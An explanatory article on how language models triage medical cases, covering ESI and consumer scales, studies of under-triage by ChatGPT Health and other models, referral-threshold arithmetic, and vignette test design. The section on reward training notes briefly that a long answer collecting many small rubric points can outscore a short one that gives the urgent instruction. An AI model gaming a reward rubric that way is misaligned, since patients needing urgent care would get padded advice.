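# Triage and escalation by medical language models, and whether reward training makes them consistent

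## What triage and escalation are, and how a model is trained by reward

Triage is deciding how urgently a person needs medical care and where they should get it. Nurses do this at the front desk of emergency departments, call handlers do it by telephone, and general practices do it when they sort the day's appointment requests. The outcome is called a disposition, such as going to the emergency department now, seeing a doctor within 48 hours, or staying at home and managing the problem there. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now give this kind of advice to the public, and researchers have tested them as an aid to hospital triage staff. Escalation means passing a case to a more urgent service or to a human clinician. A model that works without a clinician present needs a way to recognise when to escalate.

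### One patient, from first message to disposition

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 36-year-old man with asthma who is wheezing and has used his rescue inhaler four times without relief, which he could report to a chatbot from home.

Whoever handles the message first looks for red flags, which are symptoms or findings that may indicate serious illness and call for prompt action. He has already reported one, since the drug that normally opens his airways has failed four times. To check for others, the responder asks whether he can speak in full sentences or only two or three words at a time, whether he is leaning forward on his hands to breathe, whether he makes a harsh noise when he breathes in, and whether he is drowsy or confused. These signs all appear in the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency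 Severity Index Handbook* (2023), the manual for the triage method that 94% of US emergency departments use.

A yes to any of these questions makes the case worse, but a no to all of them does not make it safe. Three physicians, Ramaswamy among them, fixed "emergency department" as the correct disposition for this man on his symptoms alone. They fixed the same one for a second version of the case, which adds measurements: oxygen saturation of 93–94%, reduced peak flow, and a carbon dioxide level slightly above normal. The last of these matters most. People in an asthma attack usually breathe off more carbon dioxide than normal, so a raised level suggests that he is tiring. (ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, mostly recommended a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.)

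Suppose he goes to the emergency department. The triage nurse takes him through four decision points in order. The first is whether he needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as a breathing tube, and he does not. The second is whether his situation is high-risk. It is, because he is in respiratory distress and could deteriorate rapidly, even though he is getting enough oxygen for now. The nurse assigns him level 2 and the process stops. If the nurse had thought his distress was mild, the third step would have been to count the kinds of resources he would probably need, and inhaled medication plus blood tests would have put him at level 3. The fourth step is to check that level against his vital signs. For an adult, the nurse must reconsider if the heart rate is above 100, the breathing rate is above 20 breaths a minute or oxygen saturation is below 92%. His saturation would have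 been just high enough not to trigger this check, so his breathing rate might have been the only remaining sign of the mistake.

### Two scales

The method the nurse used is the Emergency Severity Index, or ESI. Ramaswamy and colleagues used a simpler scale, written for people at home.

| Scale | Level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ESI | 1 | Needs an immediate lifesaving intervention |
| ESI | 2 | High-risk, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress |
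| ESI | 3 | Stable, probably needs more than one kind of resource |
| ESI | 4 | Stable, probably needs one kind of resource |
| ESI | 5 | Stable, probably needs none |
| Consumer | A | Monitor at home |
| Consumer | B | See a doctor within weeks |
| Consumer | C | See a doctor within 24–48 hours |
| Consumer | D | Go to the emergency department now |

The two cannot be converted into each other. ESI applies to patients who have already come to the hospital, so it has no level for "you did not need to come". Its lower three levels also measure workload more than danger. A cut that needs stitches is level 4 because stitching counts as one resource, and a request for a repeat prescription is level 5. A model that predicts ESI levels well has therefore partly learned to predict which tests a hospital will order. ESI sets no waiting times, but Hong Kong's public hospitals use a five-level scale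 with targets of 0, 10, 30, 120 and 180 minutes, according to *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026).

This makes "wrong by one level" an unreliable measure of how serious an error is. An error between C and D on the consumer scale can keep someone with failing lungs at home for two days, while one between ESI 4 and ESI 5 changes little.

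### The two errors

Under-triage is a disposition less urgent than the case requires, and over-triage is one more urgent than it requires. Under-triage harms the patient by delaying or preventing treatment. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat over-triage mainly as extra use of health services, which is fair for a single unnecessary visit but leaves out the effect on other patients. Wong and Wong point out that over-triage draws staff towards people who are less ill. It can also worsen crowding and boarding (patients waiting in the emergency department for a bed on a ward), both of which they link to worse outcomes.

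Crowding can then lead to under-triage. The Emergency Nurses Association reports that nurses in crowded departments have tended to assign levels based on how many beds are free, and that colleagues press them to downgrade patients when the department is full. The association calls this practice dangerous but not uncommon, and removed wording from the current version of ESI to discourage it.

According to the same handbook, US emergency departments had more than 143 million visits in 2018, or about 390,000 a day. OpenAI says over 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health each day. If one in a hundred of them went to an emergency department unnecessarily, there would be more than 400,000 extra visits a day. The comparison is crude, because those users live all over the world and many have no acute symptoms, but it shows why a model cannot achieve safety simply by sending everyone to hospital.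 Somebody has to judge how many times worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral, a number called the cost ratio.

Human triage is a modest standard to beat. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) studied 5.3 million adult visits to 21 US hospitals and estimated that about a third received the wrong level. Triage identified 66% of critically ill patients. The Emergency Nurses Association cites research in which nurses were about 43% accurate at the second decision point, which settles the asthma patient's level. It also cites a finding that experienced nurses tend to under-triage and newer ones to over-triage, and several studies in which older patients and patients from minorities were under-triaged. A model that learns from past triage records could learn the same tendencies.

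A model's triage errors can be mostly in one direction. Wong and Wong gave DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, 236 real triage notes from Hong Kong with only instructions, and it over-triaged 68 patients and under-triaged 4. These counts include only errors that put a patient in the wrong one of three broad bands of urgency.

### Where language models do this work

Consumer chat is by far the largest setting. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports more than 800 million regular users of ChatGPT, a quarter of whom ask a health question in a given week. Seven in ten health conversations in the US take place outside 8am to 5pm, and more than 580,000 messages a week come from places over half an hour's drive from a general hospital. These are the company's own counts, and they include questions about insurance claims and billing as well as symptoms, so the number of people asking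 whether to go to hospital is smaller and less certain.

OpenAI announced a dedicated health service on 7 January (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026) and opened it to adults across the US on 23 July (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Users can connect their medical records and Apple Health data. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026, and Yam's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) lists self-diagnosis among the reasons for using chatbots. Nearly all of those who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. This is weak evidence of safety, because a person who is wrongly told to stay at home but happens to recover will probably also find the advice helpful.

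Triage also takes place by telephone and through online request forms. A telephone nurse can hear the caller's breathing but cannot measure oxygen, so the nurse relies mostly on questions. With an online form, staff cannot hear the patient either. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reports that online consultation requests in England rose from 2.7 million in October 2023 to 8.3 million in October 2025, and that automated systems increasingly route such requests before any clinician sees them. The review found four prospective studies of automated triage with real primary care patients, all of older tools built on fixed rules or decision trees. In one, a Dutch app agreed with telephone nurses in 102 of 126 cases and gave less urgent advice than they did in 14. The review found no such study of a language model.

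At emergency desks, the model normally gives a second opinion. Wong and Wong propose a system that flags cases where its triage level differs from the nurse's, and the nurse decides. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, tested commercial models on recorded triage conversations from Korean emergency care, which are closer to real triage than tidy written summaries. The amount of information available varies between these settings, so *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (2025) simulates two users, one who gives only symptoms and a clinician who also has initial clinical data.

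The last group is software agents inside clinics, which use a language model to read records, sort messages and take actions. An agent's wrong disposition may appear only as a message in the wrong queue, rather than as advice that someone could question. In an early example, *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages* (2024), ChatGPT sorted 150 invented messages from kidney patients into three levels of urgency. It placed 140 correctly in the first round but rated 4 of the 50 emergencies too low. In a working inbox, nobody would have known about those four until a staff member reached them, so an agent needs a way to send a case to a person immediately.

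### What safe behaviour requires beyond the right label

A model can give the correct disposition when tested alone and still not help a patient choose it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten written scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK. Some used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all since superseded), and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right disposition in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right disposition in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. The participants were only acting out an illness, but the points where their conversations with the models failed are still informative.

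One was missing information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only partial information. In 7 of those 16, the user added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. A safe model therefore starts by asking for the facts that would change the disposition. Bean and colleagues also found two users who described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. ESI treats a sudden, severe headache as a red flag, so the obvious question in such a case is how quickly the pain came on. But if the patient may already be in danger, questions must not delay the instruction to get help.

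The other breakdown came after the model answered. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, yet many users left it out of their final answer. On average, a model suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only a third of these were right, so a layperson had to choose between them. It seems sensible to put an urgent instruction in the first sentence, before the explanation and the list of possible causes. The instruction also has to be one the person can follow. In a single conversation, one model recommended calling a partial US phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

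A disposition is based on the patient's current condition, but some emergencies become apparent only over hours. Safety-netting addresses this by telling patients which changes should make them seek more urgent care. Another of Ramaswamy's cases is a 24-year-old with a mild sore throat who can eat and drink and should stay home. A good answer would also tell him that he needs emergency care at once if he can no longer swallow his saliva or his breathing becomes noisy.

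When a case is still unclear after every reasonable question, a safe model hands it over to a person and passes on what it has learned. In emergency nursing, doubt can itself raise the triage level. If a patient arrives confused and nobody knows their history, the Emergency Nurses Association tells the nurse to assume the confusion is new and assign level 2. A model that applied this rule to every small doubt would escalate everyone, so the rule has to be limited to important doubts.

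### How a model learns from examples and from reward

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. Developers then train it to imitate examples that pair a question with a good answer. For triage, these might be patients' messages with replies written by physicians. This method works well for tone and for common situations. But someone has to write every answer, and imitation teaches the model little about which mistakes matter, because a reply that sends the asthma patient to hospital may differ by only a few words from one that sends him to bed.

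Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, usually comes afterwards. The model at that point, called the starting model, writes several answers to the same question. Each answer gets a numerical score, the reward, and training adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Repeating this over many thousands of questions changes the model's behaviour. Nobody has to write ideal answers at this stage, but the training needs a way to score the model's attempts. In mathematics, scoring is often easy because a short program can compare the model's final answer with the known solution.

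In medicine, a program of that sort can check only part of an answer. Where clinicians have specified the correct disposition, it can test whether the model chose it. It cannot easily tell whether the model asked about breathlessness, put the advice to go to hospital first or said when to come back, and two good replies may be worded very differently. Developers therefore use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and a second language model, the judge, to decide which criteria an answer meets. A rubric for the asthma patient might give ten points for sending him to the emergency department now, five for saying so at the start and two for naming the signs that call for an ambulance, and subtract ten for suggesting that he wait until morning. The total becomes the reward. The weights have to be right as well as the criteria, because an answer that collects enough small points for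 thoroughness can outscore a short one that tells him to go.

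## Deciding how much risk should trigger a referral

Once someone decides how many unnecessary referrals are as bad as one missed emergency, a short calculation gives the probability of an emergency at which a model should start referring patients.

### The referral threshold

Let p be the probability that a patient needs emergency care. C_FN is the cost of a missed emergency (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of an unnecessary referral (a false positive). Sending the patient to hospital is a mistake only if there is no emergency, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Advising the patient to stay away is a mistake only if there is one, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Referring is the better choice when

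p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the referral threshold. It depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so nobody has to assign an absolute value to either. If a missed emergency is r times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the threshold is 1/(1 + r).

| Cost ratio | Referral threshold | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
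| 1 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 5 | 1/6 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 1/11 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1/101 | 1.0% |

A ratio of 10 means that a missed emergency counts as ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, so a service will refer up to ten people unnecessarily to find one more emergency. The ratio can also be below 1. If an unnecessary referral were ten times as bad as a missed emergency, the threshold would be 10/11, and a patient who was 90% likely to be in danger would not be referred.

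Suppose two clinicians agree that a patient has a 12% chance of needing emergency care. One uses a ratio of 5 and keeps the patient at home, while the other uses a ratio of 10 and refers the patient. More medical knowledge would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree about the medicine.

*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces the idea of a treatment threshold to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer on when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, and notes that the idea also covers referral to a higher level of care. *The threshold model revisited* starts from four outcomes: treated or untreated, with the disease or without it. The benefit and harm of treatment are differences between these outcomes. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes the threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit is what treatment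 gains for someone with the disease and the harm is what it does to someone without the disease.

The harm of missing an emergency is therefore the damage that prompt care would have prevented. The ratio of this harm to the harm of an unnecessary referral is lower for a deadly illness that hospitals can do little about than for a treatable one. Clinicians already act on such differences without writing them down. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. A single ratio for all emergencies averages over conditions that should each have their own.

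Real triage also has more than two outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 10 for keeping an emergency at home and 6 for sending it to a doctor within 48 hours, since some of the harm is still avoidable. An unnecessary visit has a penalty of 1 at the emergency department and 0.2 at the doctor's. Staying home then has the lowest expected penalty when p is below about 5%, the doctor between 5% and 12%, and the emergency department above 12%. Adding the middle option raises the threshold for the emergency department from 9% to 12%, because the alternative is now a doctor's visit, which is less dangerous than staying at home.

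### What a policy does to a thousand people

Suppose 1,000 people consult a chatbot and 20 of them have an emergency. A model that catches 95% of emergencies finds 19 and misses one. Its false-alarm rate is the share of the other 980 people it sends to hospital. At a rate of 12%, about 118 people go needlessly, and at 28%, about 274. Both rates are realistic for current models, as the next part of this section explains.

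The same model has very different effects where emergencies are rarer or more common.

| Emergencies per 1,000 people | Missed, if the model catches 95% | Sent needlessly at 12% | Sent needlessly at 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 120 | 279 |
| 20 | 1 | 118 | 274 |
| 200 | 10 | 96 | 224 |

With 2 emergencies per 1,000 people and a 12% false-alarm rate, the model refers 63 people needlessly for every emergency it finds. With 200 emergencies per 1,000, it refers about one person needlessly for every two it finds. Nobody has good figures for the share of chatbot users who have an emergency, and it surely differs between a general health chat and a hospital's nurse line.

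Weighing missed emergencies against needless referrals can make a model look worse than referring nobody. In the population with 20 emergencies, suppose the ratio is 10, so that one missed emergency counts as much as ten needless referrals. The model with the 12% rate then has a weighted total of 128, from 118 needless referrals and one missed emergency. The model with the 28% rate has a total of 284, while referring nobody misses all 20 emergencies and has a total of only 200. Anyone who finds that result absurd must hold a ratio higher than 10, and above about 14 the 28% model has a lower total than referring nobody.

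Suppose that raising the false-alarm rate from 12% to 28% would also catch the last 5% of emergencies. If 20 in every 1,000 people have an emergency, the change would add 157 needless referrals to find one more patient, which is justified only if missing an emergency is more than 157 times as harmful as a needless referral. If 200 in every 1,000 do, it would add 128 needless referrals to find ten more patients, or about 13 each. A setting that suits people already waiting at an emergency department could therefore cause far too many needless referrals among the general public.

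The formula for the threshold does not include how common emergencies are, because p already has to take that into account. If a pattern of symptoms is ten times as common in emergencies as in other cases, someone with it has about a 2% chance of an emergency in the first population in the table, 17% in the second and 71% in the third. At a cost ratio of 10, the first person should stay at home and the other two should go to hospital, even though all three might type the same message. The developer therefore has to tell the model what kind of service it is being used in, or correct for this afterwards.

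### Telling poor judgement from a high threshold

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health under-triaged more than half of the clear emergencies in their test. A model could fail like this because it does not recognise the danger, or because it recognises the danger but requires too much certainty before sending anyone to hospital. Better medical training would help with the first problem, and giving missed emergencies more weight relative to unnecessary referrals would help with the second.

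In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University tried to separate the two. They reused the written cases from the earlier study. One describes a 58-year-old former smoker who passed red urine once that morning, without pain, and now feels fine. They first asked the model for the probability that he needed emergency care, without mentioning costs or any later decision, so that the number would reflect only the model's assessment of his condition. In a separate query, they asked for a yes or no on whether he should go to the emergency department now.

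They then repeated the yes-or-no question with seven stated cost ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1. They tested six models: GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash. They ran each model at three settings for how much it reasons before answering, for a total of 18 configurations.

A model's implied cost ratio can be calculated from its probability estimates and its decisions. If it tends to say yes when its own estimate is above 25% and no when it is below, its threshold is 25% and its implied ratio is 3. Real decisions don't always split cleanly at one probability, so Yamin and colleagues fitted a logistic model, a standard statistical curve for yes-or-no choices, and took the threshold that best reproduced the decisions. This step doesn't require correct answers, because it compares the model's decisions only with its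 own estimates.

Testing the probabilities themselves requires cases with known correct answers. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The curve shows the share of emergencies the model would catch and the share of other patients it would refer needlessly at each possible threshold.

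Yamin and colleagues used two sets of cases. The strict set excludes patients whom the physicians considered urgent without being sure they needed the emergency department immediately. The expanded set counts these patients as emergencies and adds textbook cases.

| | Strict set | Expanded set |
|---|---|---|
| Case variants | 576 | 1,248 |
| Counted as emergencies | 64 | 640 |
| AUROC, four models at high reasoning | 0.95–0.99 | 0.88–0.94 |
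| Emergencies referred when GPT-5-mini was given a ratio of 5 or 10 | up roughly 50% | up roughly 30% |
| Unnecessary referrals under the same instruction | no increase | marginal increase |

The models ranked patients well, but their default decisions differed widely. In the strict set, ChatGPT Health had caught about 48% of emergencies with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The other leading models, when given no ratio, caught 94–100% with false-alarm rates between 12% and 28%. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the reported under-triage comes from an unstated preference against referral, and a smaller part from an inability to recognise emergencies.

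That conclusion is plausible, but the strict set supports it only weakly. Each case appears in 16 versions that vary details such as the patient's race and sex, so the 64 emergencies come from only four written cases. A model that recognises those four will look excellent. Leaving out the ambiguous patients also makes ranking easier, and the AUROCs fall when those patients are included. The expanded set is a harder test, but its labels are debatable because the physicians were unsure about 448 of its 640 emergencies.

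When the instruction stated the ratio, GPT-5-mini caught many more emergencies on the strict set with no increase in needless referrals. A lower threshold alone would rarely do that, because it normally sends more people needlessly as well. Stating the ratio may also have made the model's decisions follow its own probabilities more closely.

### Why the threshold does not explain everything

Yamin and colleagues could not rerun ChatGPT Health because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer publicly accessible, and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions, safeguards or exact configuration. Yamin and colleagues used GPT-5-mini instead because reports named it as the underlying model. Its decisions also matched ChatGPT Health's published decisions more often than any other model's did, which supports the substitution but does not make the two systems the same.

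Even with this stand-in, the threshold explains only part of the shortfall. At the same false-alarm rate, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed, and no single cost ratio can explain that gap. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the product may not have followed one consistent rule. The gap was much smaller on the expanded set.

When nobody stated a ratio, the defaults recovered from the 18 configurations ranged from moderate to strong weighting towards safety, measured against their own probabilities. Yet the product apparently built on one of these models behaved as if it were strongly weighted towards avoiding referrals. Its hidden instructions might explain the difference, or the form of the question might. Ramaswamy and colleagues offered four dispositions, including a doctor within 24–48 hours, while Yamin and colleagues offered only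 yes or no. A model may hedge on a frightening case by picking a middle option, which a yes-or-no question does not allow. Testing GPT-5-mini with both forms of the question would show how much the form matters.

### Stating the ratio in the prompt

A developer can easily correct an unsafe default if the model follows whatever ratio it is told to use. Some models did this better than others. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the stated ratio closely over most of the range, as did GPT-5.4 even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models with reasoning switched off hardly responded, even to extreme ratios. Both Claude models shifted in the right direction at every setting, but by less than instructed, especially at ratios of 1:10 and 100:1.

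A service is faster and cheaper to run when its model reasons briefly or not at all. If a developer tests a cost instruction on a slower version that reasons at length and then deploys the fast one, the instruction may lose most of its effect.

The instruction was also more technical than what a clinic would normally write. Yamin and colleagues listed a penalty for each error, told the model that it had training in decision analysis, and asked it to minimise the expected penalty. Giving the model the equivalent probability threshold instead produced similar results. It remains unclear whether "be very careful not to miss an emergency" would work as well. The queries also didn't require the model to question a patient or explain its advice, so they only show that instructions can control a single yes-or-no answer.

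### Calibration and fixed thresholds

The formula assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that about 9% of the cases it gives a 9% chance of being emergencies turn out to be emergencies. A model can rank patients perfectly without being calibrated. If it gives every emergency a probability of 40% and every other patient 30%, its AUROC is 1, but a 9% threshold would send everyone to hospital.

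Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models were poorly calibrated and that the weaker ones gave estimates in a narrow range. Some of this may come from the test sets, because emergencies make up 11% of the strict set and 51% of the expanded one, and one set of probabilities can hardly match both. Neither share is a good guide to how common emergencies are among everyday chatbot users. The labels are physicians' judgments of written cases, and there were no real patients whose outcomes could confirm them.

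A fixed threshold applied outside the model avoids part of the problem, because the model doesn't have to follow an instruction about how to weigh missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals. Clinicians label a sample of local cases and decide how many unnecessary referrals are as bad as one missed emergency. Somebody then runs the model on the sample and tries each possible cut-off on its probabilities. For each cut-off, they multiply the number of missed emergencies by the clinicians' ratio, add the number of unnecessary referrals, and choose the cut-off with the lowest total. With a ratio of 10, the best cut-off would be about 0.09 if the model's probabilities were accurate, but it might be 0.30 if the model tends to overestimate danger. An ordinary program can then apply the chosen cut-off to each new patient's estimate.

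This leaves the probabilities as inaccurate as before. It works only while the model still ranks patients well and its estimates relate to real risk as they did in the sample. A new version of the model, an influenza season or a different group of users could change that relation, so Yamin and colleagues advise re-estimating the threshold periodically.

They also say that a "modest sample" of reviewed cases would be enough. That may be enough to find a rough cut-off, but probably not to show that the cut-off is safe. Even if a model caught all 59 emergencies in a fresh sample, it could still miss close to 5% of emergencies in general, at the usual 95% confidence. If 20 in 1,000 people have an emergency, a service would have to review about 3,000 unselected cases to find 59. It could review fewer by deliberately collecting emergencies, but it would then have to correct for their artificially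 high share when choosing the cut-off.

### Official tolerances

Some medical bodies have published such figures. The closest match to the formula comes from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance for England. Its guideline on suspected cancer recommends urgent referral or testing when symptoms carry at least a 3% risk of cancer, which implies a cost ratio of about 32. Few recommendations in the previous guideline had gone below 5%, which implies a ratio of 19.

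NICE's committee lowered the threshold to 3% to improve diagnosis, after considering the expense and clinical drawbacks of referring more people. For children and young people it went below 3%, without setting an exact number. NICE has since acknowledged that the threshold is a pragmatic choice based on consensus. The threshold is for cancer, where the delay at stake is usually weeks, so it should not carry over to emergency triage, but the procedure is worth copying. A named body chose a probability, explained its reasons and made an exception for a group it wanted to protect more.

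Trauma care has tolerances for both under-triage and over-triage when ambulance crews decide whether an injured person should go to a specialist trauma centre. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2014) sets a goal of less than 5% under-triage, or 1% or less if a system counts only potentially preventable deaths among patients taken elsewhere. The manual also reports general agreement that 25–35% over-triage is acceptable. It gives priority to avoiding under-triage because delay can kill, but warns that over-triage can also affect survival in a mass-casualty event.

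Trauma specialists do not fully agree on these numbers. The Eastern Association for the Surgery of Trauma's *Triage of the Trauma Patient* describes the College's scheme for ambulance crews as based on 5–10% under-triage and 30–50% over-triage. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* cites a Dutch under-triage limit of 10%. It also states that no trauma system that includes all of a region's hospitals meets the Dutch or the American limit while keeping over-triage acceptable.

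The standards have also been revised since 2014. The American College of Surgeons' *VRC 2022 Standards Q&As* tell trauma centres to use the 2022 standards independently of earlier versions, and the College's *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2026) takes effect in October 2027. Anyone who quotes the 2014 percentages should give their date.

A percentage of this kind is also meaningless without a stated denominator. One method in the 2014 manual divides the number of severely injured patients who did not get a full trauma team by the number of all patients who did not get one. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation*, a Swedish study of when hospitals call out their trauma teams, reports that 50 severely injured patients did not get the full team under the old criteria. They were 4.8% of the 1,037 patients who went without it, which is within the 5% tolerance, but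 54% of the 93 severely injured patients. After new criteria came in, the first figure rose to 7.1% and the second fell to 49%, so whether triage appeared to improve depended on the method, though neither change was statistically clear.

Over-triage can also be measured in two ways. The trauma figure is a percentage of everyone sent to the trauma centre, while a false-alarm rate is a percentage of everyone who did not need to go. Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, calculated both for 281,268 injured adults in Ontario. Of the patients with minor injuries, 12.3% went to a trauma centre, but these patients made up 52.9% of those who arrived directly at one.

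The trauma tolerance would be far too strict for a chatbot. In the example with 20 emergencies among 1,000 people, a model with a 12% false-alarm rate sends 137 people to hospital, 118 of whom (86%) do not need to go. To reduce this share to 35% while still catching 19 emergencies, the model could send only about ten people needlessly, a false-alarm rate of about 1%. This is far below the default rate of any leading model in the strict set.

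Publishing a tolerance does not guarantee that practice will meet it either. In Ontario, 63.5% of severely injured patients went first to a hospital that was not a trauma centre. Updated guidelines coincided with an immediate 15.2% fall in under-triage, but the rate then rose by 2.4% a year. For a model, the equivalent precaution would be to measure missed emergencies continuously after release, because a threshold that was right at launch can become outdated.

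Missed cases also differ in how much harm they cause. Schellenberg's *Trauma Team Activation* reports that one trauma centre had an under-triage rate of 16%, three times the tolerated rate. It found that only 14% of the under-triaged patients died in hospital or needed emergency surgery or an urgent procedure to stop bleeding. A service that counts every miss equally may therefore set its threshold too low, or focus on preventing the less harmful misses.

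### Who should choose the ratio

Yamin and colleagues argue that no single ratio is correct for everyone. A crowded city hospital, a remote clinic, a worried parent and a public insurer could each reasonably want a different one. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of language models on triage in Nigerian primary care, accounts for this by scoring the same decisions under three sets of penalties. The first is for places with ample room for referrals and gives a penalty of 50 for missing an emergency. The second is for places whose large hospitals are nearly full and gives a penalty of 8 for referring a patient who could have been treated locally. The third is a balanced set for a clinic with moderate resources. A model could rank first under one set and lower under another, which a single accuracy score would not show.

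One reason to let each user choose the threshold is that the user suffers most from a missed emergency. But unnecessary visits also make other patients wait longer, and few people could sensibly decide during an asthma attack how many unnecessary visits are worth accepting to avoid one missed emergency. A hospital knows more about crowding, though it may be tempted to keep its beds free. Developers are poorly placed to choose alone, since they neither treat the patients they send nor are accountable for the wait.

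The most defensible arrangement is probably close to NICE's. A public body would set and explain a minimum level of caution. Local services could be more cautious, or adjust for distance and capacity within stated limits. Clinicians' judgements would be one input, and researchers have begun to pilot ways of eliciting them. No such arrangement appears to govern consumer chatbots yet. Until one does, Yamin and colleagues recommend that a system with no stated priority either ask for one or use a clearly stated default that favours safety. Only the default is practical for someone who may be having a heart attack, and the developer would have to publish its risk threshold for anyone outside the company to judge it.

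## Testing a model on written cases

Testers usually measure how often a model misses emergencies by giving it vignettes, which are short written patient cases, and comparing its dispositions with those clinicians have already judged correct. Vignettes are cheap and put no patient at risk, and a tester can change one detail while keeping the rest the same. But the error rate depends heavily on the test's design. In one experiment, the under-triage rate of the same six models on the same four emergencies ranged from 17% to 50%, depending on the wording of the message and the form of the answer.

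### Writing the cases

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on 30 scenarios written by clinicians, covering 21 areas of medicine. Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one with added findings such as vital signs and blood tests, which made 60 vignettes. They produced 16 variants of each vignette by changing four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether someone else had commented on the symptoms, and whether an obstacle such as poor insurance made care hard to get. ChatGPT Health answered each variant once, in a new conversation, between 9 and 11 January 2026, for a total of 960 responses.

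Clinicians write medically coherent cases, but these differ from the messages patients write. The vignettes give exact durations and count the uses of an inhaler, so the clinician who wrote them has already done part of the triage by deciding which facts matter. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that nobody had checked whether the vignettes resembled real messages. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that complete, orderly cases probably show the model at its best, because real users leave things out. That is plausible, but real users can also answer questions, and the model was told not to ask any in this test.

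Leaving out findings can also make a case unlikely. One vignette describes a 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes who is thirsty, slightly nauseated and urinating a lot. He has diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. The symptoms-only version omits the measurements but keeps the same correct disposition. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out that someone with known type 1 diabetes would normally have a glucose reading. A realistic patient without one would not yet know he has diabetes, which would make it a different case with a different correct disposition.

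On vignettes with one correct disposition, the added findings raised ChatGPT Health's accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. Most of the gain came from mild cases. When the patient should have stayed at home, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor 95.3% of the time without findings and 34.4% of the time with them. A test that always supplied laboratory results would overstate the product's accuracy for its users, most of whom have none.

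### Deciding what counts as correct

Testers call the correct disposition for a case its reference label. Three physicians, all members of the research team, labelled the vignettes independently, using guidelines that one of them had compiled. Their agreement was 0.90 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This is high, but the shared guidelines make it weaker evidence that other doctors would choose the same labels.

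A physician on Fraile Navarro's team disagreed that the 36-year-old man with asthma had to go to the emergency department, while Ramaswamy and colleagues maintain that no experienced clinician would delay his care. One doctor's disagreement does not overturn a label based on published guidelines. But this patient accounts for most of the emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed, so the headline result depends on whether he needed emergency care.

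Other teams have a set procedure for disagreements. Franc and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, had two specialists label each simulated patient and brought in a third when the first two differed. This gives every case a label, but readers can't tell a two-to-one vote from a unanimous one unless the researchers publish the individual votes.

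Some cases have no single correct answer. For half of their vignettes, Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. For a suspected blood clot in the leg, for example, they accepted both "doctor within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now". They gave 24 vignettes this pair of labels. ChatGPT Health chose one of the two in 99.5% of its responses to these vignettes, and it picked the less urgent one 72.7% of the time.

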